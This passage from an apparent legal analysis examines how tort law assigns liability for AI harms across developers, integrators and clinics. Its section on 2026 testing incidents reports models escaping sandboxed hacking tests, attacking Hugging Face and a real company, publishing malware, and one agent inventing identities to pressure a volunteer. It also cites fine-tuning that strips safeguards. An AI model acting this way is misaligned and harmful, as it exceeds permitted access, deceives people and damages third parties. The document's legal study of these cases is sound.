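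The developer's argument would also have the perverse effect of strengthening the defence the more recklessly a model behaved, because its act would look more like an independent wrong. The developer could then argue only that nobody could have predicted the step. That is an ordinary argument about foreseeability, which depends more on the kind of harm than on the exact route to it.

### California's AB 316

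California bars the first half of the argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In the clinic case, this covers the developer, the integrator and the clinic.

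The section lets a defendant present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". It also permits evidence that other people or companies were at fault, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), as introduced that January, contained only the prohibition and did not mention companies that modify AI. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence defendants can still use.

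The developer in the clinic case therefore cannot argue that the model alone was responsible for the dose. It can still argue that the skipped tests would have missed the fault, that the overdose was unforeseeable, or that the integrator and the doctor were to blame. The drafting is a little odd, because a defendant normally has to prove an affirmative defence, whereas the plaintiff has to prove causation and foreseeability. Nothing in the wording suggests that the legislature meant to shift that burden to the defendant.

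The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", and it is indeed narrow. A company in California can no longer defend itself by arguing that the model itself caused the harm, but it can still argue that no careful company could have known the model would do so. The statute creates no new liability, so a plaintiff who cannot prove carelessness still loses.

### Vicarious liability and the negligent machine

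Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Some scholars would treat AI agents like employees and make their developers or users pay for acts that would be torts if a person had committed them. The jury would judge the agent's behaviour, so the plaintiff would not have to show what went wrong in training or what better tests would have found.

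This approach works best when the behaviour resembles an intentional tort. If an AI agent hires a hitman, for example, there is no need to define carelessness for a machine. But Ramakrishnan points out that a model may produce a diagnosis without any reasoning process that a court could call careful or careless. The usual suggestion is to compare the model's error rate with that of competent people. Suppose the dosing assistant recommends a dangerous dose for 1 percent of patients with weak kidneys, and careful doctors working alone do so for 2 percent. The assistant would then count as careful, even if the developer could have removed the fault by running one inexpensive test.

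The comparison also becomes circular once most doctors use the assistant, because its own errors then set the standard for judging it. Often no human profession does the same job as the AI, so there is no comparison to make. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a general-purpose assistant that runs a house and accidentally burns it down.

The employment analogy has gaps as well. An agent that goes online to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation has acted outside its "employment", so its principal might not be liable. A downloaded model no longer works for its developer. A model can also behave reasonably when its developer has not. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model relies on a faulty database that the developer supplied and tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. It makes more sense to ask whether the developer was careless about the database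 than whether the model was careless to trust it.

Vicarious liability has one advantage over negligence law, which rarely compensates purely financial loss. The victim of a fraudulent AI agent may have no negligence claim against a careless developer, and treating the fraud as the developer's own would fill that gap. Ramakrishnan would prefer to fill it by extending the developer's duty of care to cover agents that commit something like fraud.

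### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan's other proposal keeps negligence but makes it easier to prove. A plaintiff who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned would have done enough on breach to reach a jury, and the jury could find the developer careless without expert evidence. Courts could define a malfunction in either of two ways:

- The model behaved much as a human agent might, and the behaviour would have been seriously unlawful and injurious if a person had done it.
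- The model violated a clear safety expectation that users or third parties held.

The first definition covers an agent that steals. The second would help the clinic patient, because nobody expects a dosing tool to recommend several times the safe dose. Ramakrishnan thinks both cover a chatbot that encourages a suicide or confirms a user's delusion that his family wants to murder him.

The model for this rule is *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. He could not show what had gone wrong inside, but such accidents rarely happen without carelessness. The traditional doctrine requires that the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the harm, which the developer in the clinic case could deny. The third Restatement requires only that the accident be of a kind that ordinarily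 results from the negligence of a class of actors that includes the defendant. Ramakrishnan's rule would give judges a more specific test for when AI behaviour meets that description. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior similarly argues that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, without access to the underlying data.

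The inference is only as good as the link between malfunctions and carelessness. People have long experience of barrels, but even careful developers release models that misbehave. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quarter of models come from careless developers, and that 10 percent of those models malfunction in some serious way. If only 2 percent of the carefully developed models do so, the probability that a malfunctioning model came from a careless developer is

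(0.25 × 0.10) ÷ (0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.02) = 0.625,

or about 63 percent. If care reduces the rate only to 5 percent, the figure is 40 percent, and the malfunction alone would not justify a finding of carelessness. Ramakrishnan limits the rule to clear and egregious malfunctions partly for this reason, since those are the ones that a careful developer is most likely to find.

Strictly, the rule concerns breach, and the patient must prove causation separately. In practice it should help with both, because a jury that infers that careful testing would have caught the fault has nearly found that the missing tests made a difference. The rule doesn't help the patient choose between the developer and the integrator, since either could have introduced the fault.

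### Models that broke out of their tests

The incidents of summer 2026 are a useful test of these doctrines because they involved no criminal or customer and the laboratories published long accounts of them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a hacking test in which AI models were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The models found flaws in a software-download service and used it to reach the internet and leave one another messages. They then attacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

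Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open by mistake. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a similar break-in on a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside firm that had also built Anthropic's tests.

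Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had deliberately given the models internet access. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

Behind each break-in were several human choices:

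| Choice | What the reports describe | How the law could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training reinforced increasingly complex cheating in an OpenAI model; Anthropic found no single root cause | Negligence, but hard to link to one break-in; the malfunction rule would help |
| Test tasks | OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and these dominated the agents' messages | Negligence in designing the test |
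| Network connection | OpenAI's barrier had unknown flaws; Irregular's tests were open by mistake; AISI's were open on purpose | Negligence by whoever set up the connection or failed to check it |
| Instructions | Anthropic never stated which systems were off limits; AISI did not forbid deceiving people | Negligence; vicarious liability if the model was still pursuing its task |
| Monitoring | OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on these tests; Anthropic did not watch its tests in real time | Negligence, with unusually good evidence of causation |
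| Response to warnings | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May | Negligence, with strong evidence of foreseeability |

Ordinary negligence applies to every row because it concerns what the companies did. Product liability probably applies to none of them, since nobody had sold the models in this form. Vicarious liability fits better here than in most AI cases because the developers still controlled their models and had assigned the tasks. The break-ins also meet Ramakrishnan's first definition of a malfunction, since a person who did the same thing would probably have committed a crime.

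Anthropic could answer that its models did what a hacking exercise requires and were wrong only about where they were. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded instead that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they had been reckless. A plaintiff could use either account. On the July account, the model resembles the nurse who injects poison from a mislabelled bottle, and Anthropic helped to mislabel it. On the September account, the model had a dangerous tendency that Anthropic's own tests had missed.

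### What the laboratories' experiments prove

Some of the laboratories' experiments come close to testing but-for causation directly. Anthropic restarted its models from the middle of an incident, changed the evidence and watched what they did. When it added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often, so clearer instructions might well have protected that target. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs that it was on the real internet became stronger, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous, so better wording might have made little difference. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

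OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, and that the settings it uses for ordinary customers can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Few plaintiffs get this much help from a defendant in proving that the careless aspect of its conduct caused the harm, although OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the August monitoring system is not necessarily the one it had in July.

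The dates bear on whether AISI could have foreseen its agents' unsanctioned actions. OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests two days later. The agents in AISI's tests acted between 25 and 28 July. AISI concedes that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Legal experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect that further incidents will make it easier to call such breaches foreseeable.

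The biggest obstacle is that existing tort law offers no remedy for some purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan's example is a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, but forces the company to spend money investigating. The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted has a better claim, but much of Hugging Face's loss may be purely financial. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company can be liable under it for what an autonomous agent does. The statute requires intent, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone at the laboratories intended the break-ins. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could borrow the statute's prohibition to define a new duty of care for developers.

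### Sharing fault between a user and an agent

When an agent works for a customer, a court may also have to decide how much fault belongs to the person who gave the instruction. Yao gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

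Yao would have courts examine the interaction log and classify the step that caused the harm. If the agent chose an unauthorised means to an authorised end, as it did here, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. A customer is generally not responsible for a contractor's methods, so liability should fall on the company that let the agent make such commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. A customer who knowingly gave the agent power to sign contracts would share the fault. If the agent abandoned its task for a new goal, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", a departure so complete that the employer is no longer liable. The developer would then be strictly liable for a defective design.

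The contractor comparison is weaker than it looks. The law can excuse the customer partly because the victim can sue the contractor, but the victim cannot sue an AI agent. The frolic rule ends an employer's liability without transferring it to whoever trained the employee. Yao relies on product liability to transfer it to the developer, which leaves a gap in cases like OpenAI's, where the developer had not sold the model to anyone. One agent in that case noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work, which sounds like a frolic.

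Yao's practical proposals are more persuasive than the analogies. Developers would have to make agents ask for confirmation before taking irreversible, expensive or legally important steps, show how uncertain their advice is, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. If the company that controlled the logs failed to keep them, a court could presume that the missing information would have counted against it. A jury can check whether a confirmation step existed far more easily than it can judge whether a neural network behaved reasonably.

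*Operational Agency* instead uses the AI system's pursuit of goals as evidence of the intent of the people behind it, its predictions as evidence of their foresight, and its safety features as evidence of their standard of care. It then uses a diagram to trace each party's contribution. The inference from safety features is sound because people design them, but the other two are risky. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but nobody at Anthropic was watching in real time, so this shows nothing about what its staff foresaw. It is better evidence that the model's reasoning contained a warning sign that a monitor could have found.

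## Companies between the developer and the victim

The patient in the clinic case can sue the clinic and the integrator as well as the developer. Under negligence law, courts examine each company's conduct separately, whereas product liability can apply to any company that made the product, made part of it, or sold it.

### How liability follows a product

Until the early twentieth century, someone injured by a product could usually sue only the business that had sold it to them. New York's highest court ended that limit in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). Donald MacPherson was driving a Buick when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company. Judge Cardozo held Buick liable in negligence because an inspection would have revealed the bad wood. An integrator that builds on a developer's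 model without testing it properly is in much the same position as Buick.

Later courts stopped requiring proof of carelessness for some defects. Under section 1 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a business that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes. The patient could therefore sue the integrator over the dosing assistant even if the fault had been in the developer's model from the start. To hold the clinic liable, she would probably have to prove that it was careless, since courts generally treat medical care as a service rather than the sale of a product. Suing the developer under product liability would be harder because the developer supplied only part of the finished product.

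### The component-parts rule

Section 5 of the same Restatement makes a component supplier liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Otherwise the supplier is not liable, even if it knew what the buyer was making. Under this rule, companies do not have to investigate every product that contains their screws or chemicals.

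Courts have protected at least one maker of a general-purpose material from liability for another company's product. In the 1980s a small Texas company called Vitek made jaw implants partly from Teflon, which DuPont sold for many industrial uses. The implants broke up inside patients' jaws, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont instead. Federal appeals courts ruled for DuPont in *Apperson v. E.I. du Pont* (1994) and *In re TMJ Implants* (1996). Teflon was not defective in itself, and DuPont had told Vitek that it did not make the material for medical use. But the lawsuits frightened suppliers, and some stopped selling materials for implants. In 1998 Congress passed a statute that shields most of these suppliers from liability.

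AI developers would welcome a comparison to DuPont. The comparison works if the model was sound and the integrator used it for something it did not suit, but it is weaker if the model itself recommends the wrong dose. The model in the clinic case would give the same bad advice to anyone who asked, whereas Teflon was harmless until Vitek put it in a joint.

Other cases concern a product that becomes dangerous only in combination with another company's. Patrick O'Neil served on an aircraft carrier in the 1960s and developed mesothelioma about forty years later. Long before he came aboard, Crane and another company had supplied the ship's valves and pumps with asbestos seals inside, which the Navy had since replaced with asbestos seals from other manufacturers. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's Supreme Court held that the two companies were not liable for harm from the replacement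 seals, even though they could have foreseen their use. Under that ruling, a manufacturer is liable for harm from another company's product only if its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating the harmful combination.

The US Supreme Court was more generous to sailors in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Manufacturers had delivered pumps, turbines and other equipment to the Navy without asbestos, and the Navy then added it. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for a six-to-three majority, held that a manufacturer must warn of the danger if its product requires the dangerous part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended uses, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. The decision covers only maritime law, which gives sailors special protection.

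Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, reads *DeVries* broadly to mean that a manufacturer can be liable for a danger someone else adds if it had reason to expect the addition. Sharkey suggests that the developer of an image generator may have a duty to warn or to build in safeguards if it learns that users are fine-tuning the model on sexual images of children. But Kavanaugh rejected a test based on foreseeability alone. The turbines needed asbestos to work as intended, whereas no image generator needs training on pictures of abuse. Ordinary negligence is therefore a better basis for the duty Sharkey suggests.

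### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The component question rarely comes up in chatbot cases because the developer usually also runs the chatbot. In November 2026, for example, a North Carolina couple's suit against Google over its own Gemini model on school-issued Chromebooks reached federal court, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

The main exception is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after about ten months of conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. Garcia sued the company behind the app, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the main claims continue.

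Garcia's complaint traced the app back to Google. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed a language model called LaMDA there, and in 2021 Google refused to release it, citing the company's safety and fairness policies. They began work on their start-up while still at Google and left that November. In 2023 Google started supplying the start-up with cloud computing in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 the start-up announced a $2.7 billion deal that licensed its model to Google, and Google rehired both founders.

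Conway reasoned that Google had not supplied a component if Character.AI merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that without Google's specialised chips the app "wouldn't be a product". Conway held that these allegations were enough to plead both that Google supplied a defective component and that it substantially participated in integrating it into the app.

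Conway's point about public technology should reassure companies that publish research, but it should reassure developers that publish weights less, because the weights end up inside the finished product. Her reasoning on participation is more doubtful. Chips and cloud services keep a chatbot running but do not determine how it talks, and Garcia complained that the characters seemed too human. Conway herself cited a case in which a seat maker had not substantially participated in a car's design, although it had designed the seats with the car company. Google denied making the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

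Conway also let Garcia proceed with a claim that Google had aided and abetted the start-up. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had documented the dangers of its models and that Google had tailored its services to the start-up's needs. Conway contrasted this with *Taamneh*, where Twitter had given Islamic State only the services it gave everyone. A developer that sells the same hosted access to thousands of integrators is more like Twitter.

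Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia objected to design choices such as the lack of age checks or any way to report problems, and characters that stuttered and appeared to type like people.

Some commentators have overstated this holding, and others have understated it. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, announced in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the language model is a product and that its output is not protected speech. On speech, Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes product status as an open question, but Conway answered it for claims about the app's design.

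The judge made all these rulings before anyone had presented evidence, assuming that Garcia's factual allegations were true. Garcia never had to prove that the app contained Google's technology, that the technology was defective, or that it contributed to her son's death. *Garcia* therefore shows that one federal judge thought Florida law could make a company further up the chain liable for a chatbot. The rulings do not bind other courts, but they gave Garcia's lawyers a chance to demand the companies' documents.

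In January 2026, the companies and the founders agreed in principle to settle (Nolan 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, the defendants also settled four other cases. No appeals court reviewed the component ruling.

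*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and began looking for a buyer. Like the patients with Vitek's implants, anyone with a new claim over the app now has a strong reason to sue the richer company that allegedly supplied it.

### Apps, books and charts

Conway's distinction between design and content creates a difficulty for the clinic patient, because her injury came from information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that faulty software might be a product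 too. A dosing assistant that turns test results into a number is more like a chart than a book. A general-purpose chatbot that explains the same drug to a curious reader is harder to classify.

Courts disagree about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that treated Lyft's app as a product in 2025, and a California trial judge who ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not products. The California judge let negligence claims proceed, which is why the Los Angeles jury that found against Meta and YouTube was considering negligence. California judges may have to decide the same question in the coordinated suits over ChatGPT. There were twelve of these suits in February 2026, according to the National Law Review.

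Sharkey wants courts to stop asking whether a product is tangible and to treat AI as a product because it can cause grave harm on a massive scale. The scale of the danger is a good reason to impose strong duties on developers, but courts can also impose them through negligence law.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to classifying the model as a product is practical. Jurors may focus on design and pay too little attention to how the company tested and monitored its model. In a typical design claim, a judge tells jurors to consider the cost of a safer alternative design. But nobody designed the dosing fault, which emerged in training, and the developer went wrong by skipping the tests.

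The patient can also bring a negligence claim, but losing her design defect claim may weaken it. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court reasoned that if a car's design was not defective, its maker could not have been negligent in designing it. The patient's lawyers would need to make clear that her negligence claim is about testing.

### When an integrator changes the model

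Manufacturers often escape liability if someone substantially modified the product after the sale and the modification caused the injury. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, arrange integrators' modifications of models from slight to extensive: writing careful prompts, adjusting settings such as how random the answers are, connecting the model to the company's own documents, fine-tuning it, and distilling it, which means training a smaller model to imitate it. In their view, a company that makes a substantial modification becomes a manufacturer in its own right under EU law.

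The work that goes into a modification is a poor guide to its effect. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. When they fine-tuned the original model on ordinary, harmless examples, the share of harmful requests it complied with still rose from about 5 percent to more than 30 percent. The model is now long outdated, but developers have known since then that customers can weaken safeguards by accident. Hacker and Holweg sensibly propose a test that considers both the new risks a modification created and the computing it took.

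In American courts, a manufacturer can escape liability even for a modification it could foresee, as in *Robinson*, where an employer had cut a hole in a safety gate. But New York's highest court limited that protection in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), in which a 17-year-old shop worker had lost his hand in a meat grinder after someone removed its guard. The court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people not to use the machine without the guard, partly because a warning costs little. A developer could just as cheaply tell its customers to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning.

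A statute could settle the integrator's status. A model bill published by the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, lists "fine-tuning for resale" among the activities of a distributor. But the bill excludes deployers, defined as anyone who "integrates, or makes available" a frontier model, and that definition seems to cover many of the same companies. *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, 2026) would avoid such overlaps by treating development, fine-tuning and deployment as separate stages.

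### Warning the company in the middle

A supplier can sometimes satisfy its duty to warn by warning the next person in the chain. Under the learned intermediary rule, which applies in most states, a drug company that adequately warns the prescribing doctor does not also have to warn the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and chooses the treatment.

The developer in the clinic case could argue that the doctor was a learned intermediary, but that rule protects only companies that gave an adequate warning. A doctor who reads that the model can make mistakes does not learn that it recommends overdoses for patients with weak kidneys. The developer could not warn of this fault because it had skipped the tests that might have revealed it, but manufacturers must also warn of dangers they should have discovered.

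Suppliers of industrial materials have a similar defence when they sell to an expert buyer. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's Supreme Court held that a supplier of raw asbestos could meet its duty by adequately warning the buyer or by selling to one that already knew of the danger. The supplier also had to show that it had actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn others. The supplier lost, even though the buyer was Johns-Manville, a major asbestos company, because the evidence did not establish such reliance.

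An integrator may know as much about software as the developer does and still not know about a particular fault in the developer's model. The developer can reasonably expect the integrator to know that language models invent things, but not to know about a dosing fault that only the developer's own tests were likely to reveal. Even a perfect warning would not rule out a claim that the model's design was defective.

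### Liability for another company's copy

Some drug cases extend liability to the maker of a brand-name drug even though the patient took another company's generic version. Elizabeth Conte took a generic version of the stomach drug Reglan for almost four years and developed a serious movement disorder. In *Conte v. Wyeth* (2008), a California appeals court let her sue Wyeth, which made brand-name Reglan. The court reasoned that Wyeth could foresee that doctors would rely on its label even if the pharmacist supplied a generic.

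*T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), a California Supreme Court case, involved a pregnant woman who had taken generic terbutaline, an asthma drug, to prevent early labour. Doctors later diagnosed her twins with autism. Novartis had sold the rights to the brand-name version to another company almost six years before she took the generic. The court held unanimously that a brand-name maker must take reasonable care over the label that generic makers copy. By four votes to three, it also held that selling the rights did not automatically end Novartis's responsibility for the label.

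Much of this is explained by federal law, which requires generic drug makers to use the brand-name label. The US Supreme Court held in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) that patients therefore cannot sue generic makers under state law for inadequate warnings. Unless the original maker is liable, a patient who received a bad warning may have nobody to sue.

Most courts have nonetheless rejected California's rule. The highest courts of Iowa, in *Huck v. Wyeth* (2014), and West Virginia, in *McNair v. Johnson & Johnson* (2018), refused to make a company pay for injuries from a product it had neither made nor sold. Massachusetts allows such claims only for recklessness. Alabama's highest court sided with patients in 2014, but the legislature overturned its decision the next year. In *Garcia*, Conway relied on a similar refusal by another federal judge in Florida, who had rejected the idea that a brand-name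 label is a component of the generic drug. Conway treated Google's published technology the same way.

The Californian rule is unnecessary for a fine-tuned model, because the model still contains the original developer's weights and the component-parts rule already applies. The analogy is closer for a distilled model, which can inherit errors from the original's outputs without containing any of its weights. But no law obliges the company that distils a model to copy its mistakes. That company can test and correct its own model, and the victim can sue the company, so the best argument for the Californian rule does not apply. The case for extending the rule to distilled models is weaker still if the original developer's terms forbid distillation.

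Some inherited faults are hard to catch, however. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues had a model that favoured owls generate lists of numbers, then trained a second copy of the same base model on them. The second copy came to favour owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. The researchers did not see the effect when the two models had different bases, so it would matter most to companies that distil one version of a downloadable model into another. Those companies could not find the fault by reading the training data.

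*Conte* may be more useful when a developer has published something misleading about its model. Suppose a developer states in its safety report that the model calculates doses reliably, and an integrator relies on that statement when it distils the model into a dosing product. The report then has the same role as Wyeth's label. A Californian patient hurt by the product could argue that the developer carelessly misled the integrator about a physical danger, even though the product contains none of the developer's weights.

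### Three versions of the clinic case

If the developer has kept the original model, experts can run it and the dosing assistant on the same patients, as Hacker and Holweg recommend. Suppose they use the records of 1,000 patients with weak kidneys. These invented results would point to different causes:

| Source of the fault | Dangerous doses from the original model | Dangerous doses from the assistant | Developer's position in product liability |
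|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 60 | Liable if the fault is a defect in the model itself |
| Fine-tuning | 2 | 60 | Probably not liable unless it substantially participated |
| Fine-tuning that removed a safeguard | 60, of which 57 carry a reminder to check kidney function | 60, with no reminders | Uncertain |

The integrator sold the assistant, so it is liable in all three versions if the assistant was a defective product. It may be able to recover some of the damages it pays from the developer, depending on their contract.

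If the fault was in the original model, the patient can use the first part of the component-parts rule. In many states she would have to show that a safer design was feasible, and a competitor's model that passes the same test would be good evidence. The developer would reply that, like DuPont, it sold a general-purpose material and left medical uses to others. That reply is much weaker if the developer advertised the model to medical companies.

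If fine-tuning created the fault, the patient has to show that the developer substantially participated in the integration. Under the Restatement's official comments, technical services or advice alone are not enough, so the developer should not be liable merely for running the fine-tuning on its own computers. *Garcia* partly supports the patient because computing services counted toward participation there, but Google had allegedly tailored those services to one customer. The patient's case would be stronger if the developer's engineers had helped choose the training records. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* likewise proposes that courts consider how far each company participated in the outcome that caused the harm.

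Hacker and Holweg think it reasonable to attribute the fault to the integrator if the original model passes standard tests. This is a good starting point, but some weaknesses appear only after fine-tuning. Experts could check for these by fine-tuning a competitor's model on the same prescribing records. If the competitor's model remains safe, something about the developer's model must have contributed to the overdose.

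If fine-tuning removed a safeguard, the developer would compare the integrator to the employer in *Robinson*. But the integrator removed the reminders unintentionally, by training the model on short prescribing records that contained none. The model also gave wrong doses before anyone fine-tuned it. The patient could argue that a safeguard should survive the kind of customisation the developer sells, and that under *Liriano* the developer should at least have warned integrators that fine-tuning might remove it.

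### Where product liability stops

Product liability requires a sale or some other commercial distribution, and Ramakrishnan lists several ways in which an AI model could injure people without one:

- A thief steals the weights from the developer or intercepts them on their way to a government laboratory.
- The developer gives an unreleased model to a trusted tester, and someone on the tester's staff misuses it.
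- The developer uses the model only within its own business, for example as a sales agent on message boards, and the model confirms a stranger's delusions about his brother, whom he then attacks.
- The developer publishes the weights without a commercial motive, and the model encourages a teenager to harm himself.

Publishing weights is the hardest of these to classify. Under section 20 of the product liability Restatement, a company that gives a product away can still be a commercial distributor, provided it does so to promote its business. A developer that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services may well qualify, but a university that publishes them for research almost certainly does not. If the model in the clinic case had come from a university, the patient could still bring a product liability claim against the integrator, but to recover from the university she would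 have to prove it was negligent.

Courts could extend product liability to free releases, but Ramakrishnan points out that this would make people liable who should not be. Everyone in the chain of distribution can be liable for a defective product, so a hobbyist who downloaded a free model and used it in a free app he put online would be liable for the model's defects along with the developer, even if he had no way to discover them.

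Even a commercially hosted model may depend on systems that the developer never sells. Suppose a separate internal model monitors for misuse and fails to detect a cyberattack. Whether that failure is a product defect could depend on how the developer's engineers connected the two models. In a negligence claim, the jury would only have to decide whether the developer had monitored its customers carefully enough.

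## Dividing one loss among many contributors

Suppose the jury in the clinic case finds that the developer, the integrator and the clinic were all careless, that the patient's overdose would not have happened if any one of them had been careful, and that it cost her $1 million. The jury assigns 15 percent of the responsibility to the developer, 35 percent to the integrator and 50 percent to the clinic, which has since gone bankrupt without insurance. How much the developer has to pay depends mostly on which state she sued in.

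### Who bears the missing half

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any one of the three companies. The usual justification is that an overdose is a single injury and each company caused all of it. A company that pays more than its share can then sue the others for contribution, meaning repayment of some or all of the excess. Under several liability, each company pays only its own share, so the victim bears the share of any company that can't pay.

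The percentages come from comparative fault, the system by which juries divide responsibility among everyone involved, including the victim. A few states still deny compensation to a victim who was even slightly careless. The rest reduce it, and many deny it entirely once the victim's share reaches 50 or 51 percent. The clinic patient did nothing wrong, but a user who deliberately bypassed a chatbot's safeguards could lose much of their compensation.

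Once juries could assign percentages, legislators found it harder to explain why a company with 15 percent of the fault should pay for a bankrupt one with 50 percent. Since the 1980s most states have abolished or limited joint and several liability. These are some of the results for the patient, assuming in the last row that $600,000 of her loss is medical bills and lost earnings and $400,000 is pain and suffering:

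| Rule | Developer pays | Integrator pays | Patient goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several; she collects from the developer, and the integrator repays only its own 35% | $650,000 | $350,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several; the two solvent companies split the clinic's share in proportion to their own | $300,000 | $700,000 | $0 |
| Several only (Arizona, with exceptions) | $150,000 | $350,000 | $500,000 |
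| Joint and several only for a defendant with more than 50% of the fault (Texas) | $150,000 | $350,000 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several for financial losses, several for pain and suffering (California) | $240,000 | $560,000 | $200,000 |

In the second row, the developer has 15 of the remaining 50 points of fault, so it pays 30 percent. The California figure is 30 percent of the financial losses plus 15 percent of the pain and suffering.

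The outcomes differ even more if the integrator goes bankrupt too. The developer would then owe the full $1 million under joint and several liability but still only $150,000 in Arizona. In California it would owe $660,000, or $800,000 if the patient also won a product liability claim, because courts there generally hold companies that supplied the same defective product jointly liable for pain and suffering as well. This is a realistic case because a start-up that builds on a large developer's model may well have few assets.

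### Distance as a discount

A judge must answer yes or no on proximate cause, but a jury that assigns percentages can treat the same causal distance as a matter of degree. Under the Restatement's volume on apportionment, published in 2000, jurors should consider how risky each party's conduct was, what each party knew, and how strong the causal connection was between the conduct and the harm. The developer's lawyers can therefore argue again that the integrator retrained the model, that fourteen months passed, and that a doctor approved the dose, even though these arguments failed on proximate cause. In *Rutherford*, the Californian asbestos case, the jury assigned Owens-Illinois only 1.2 percent of the fault.

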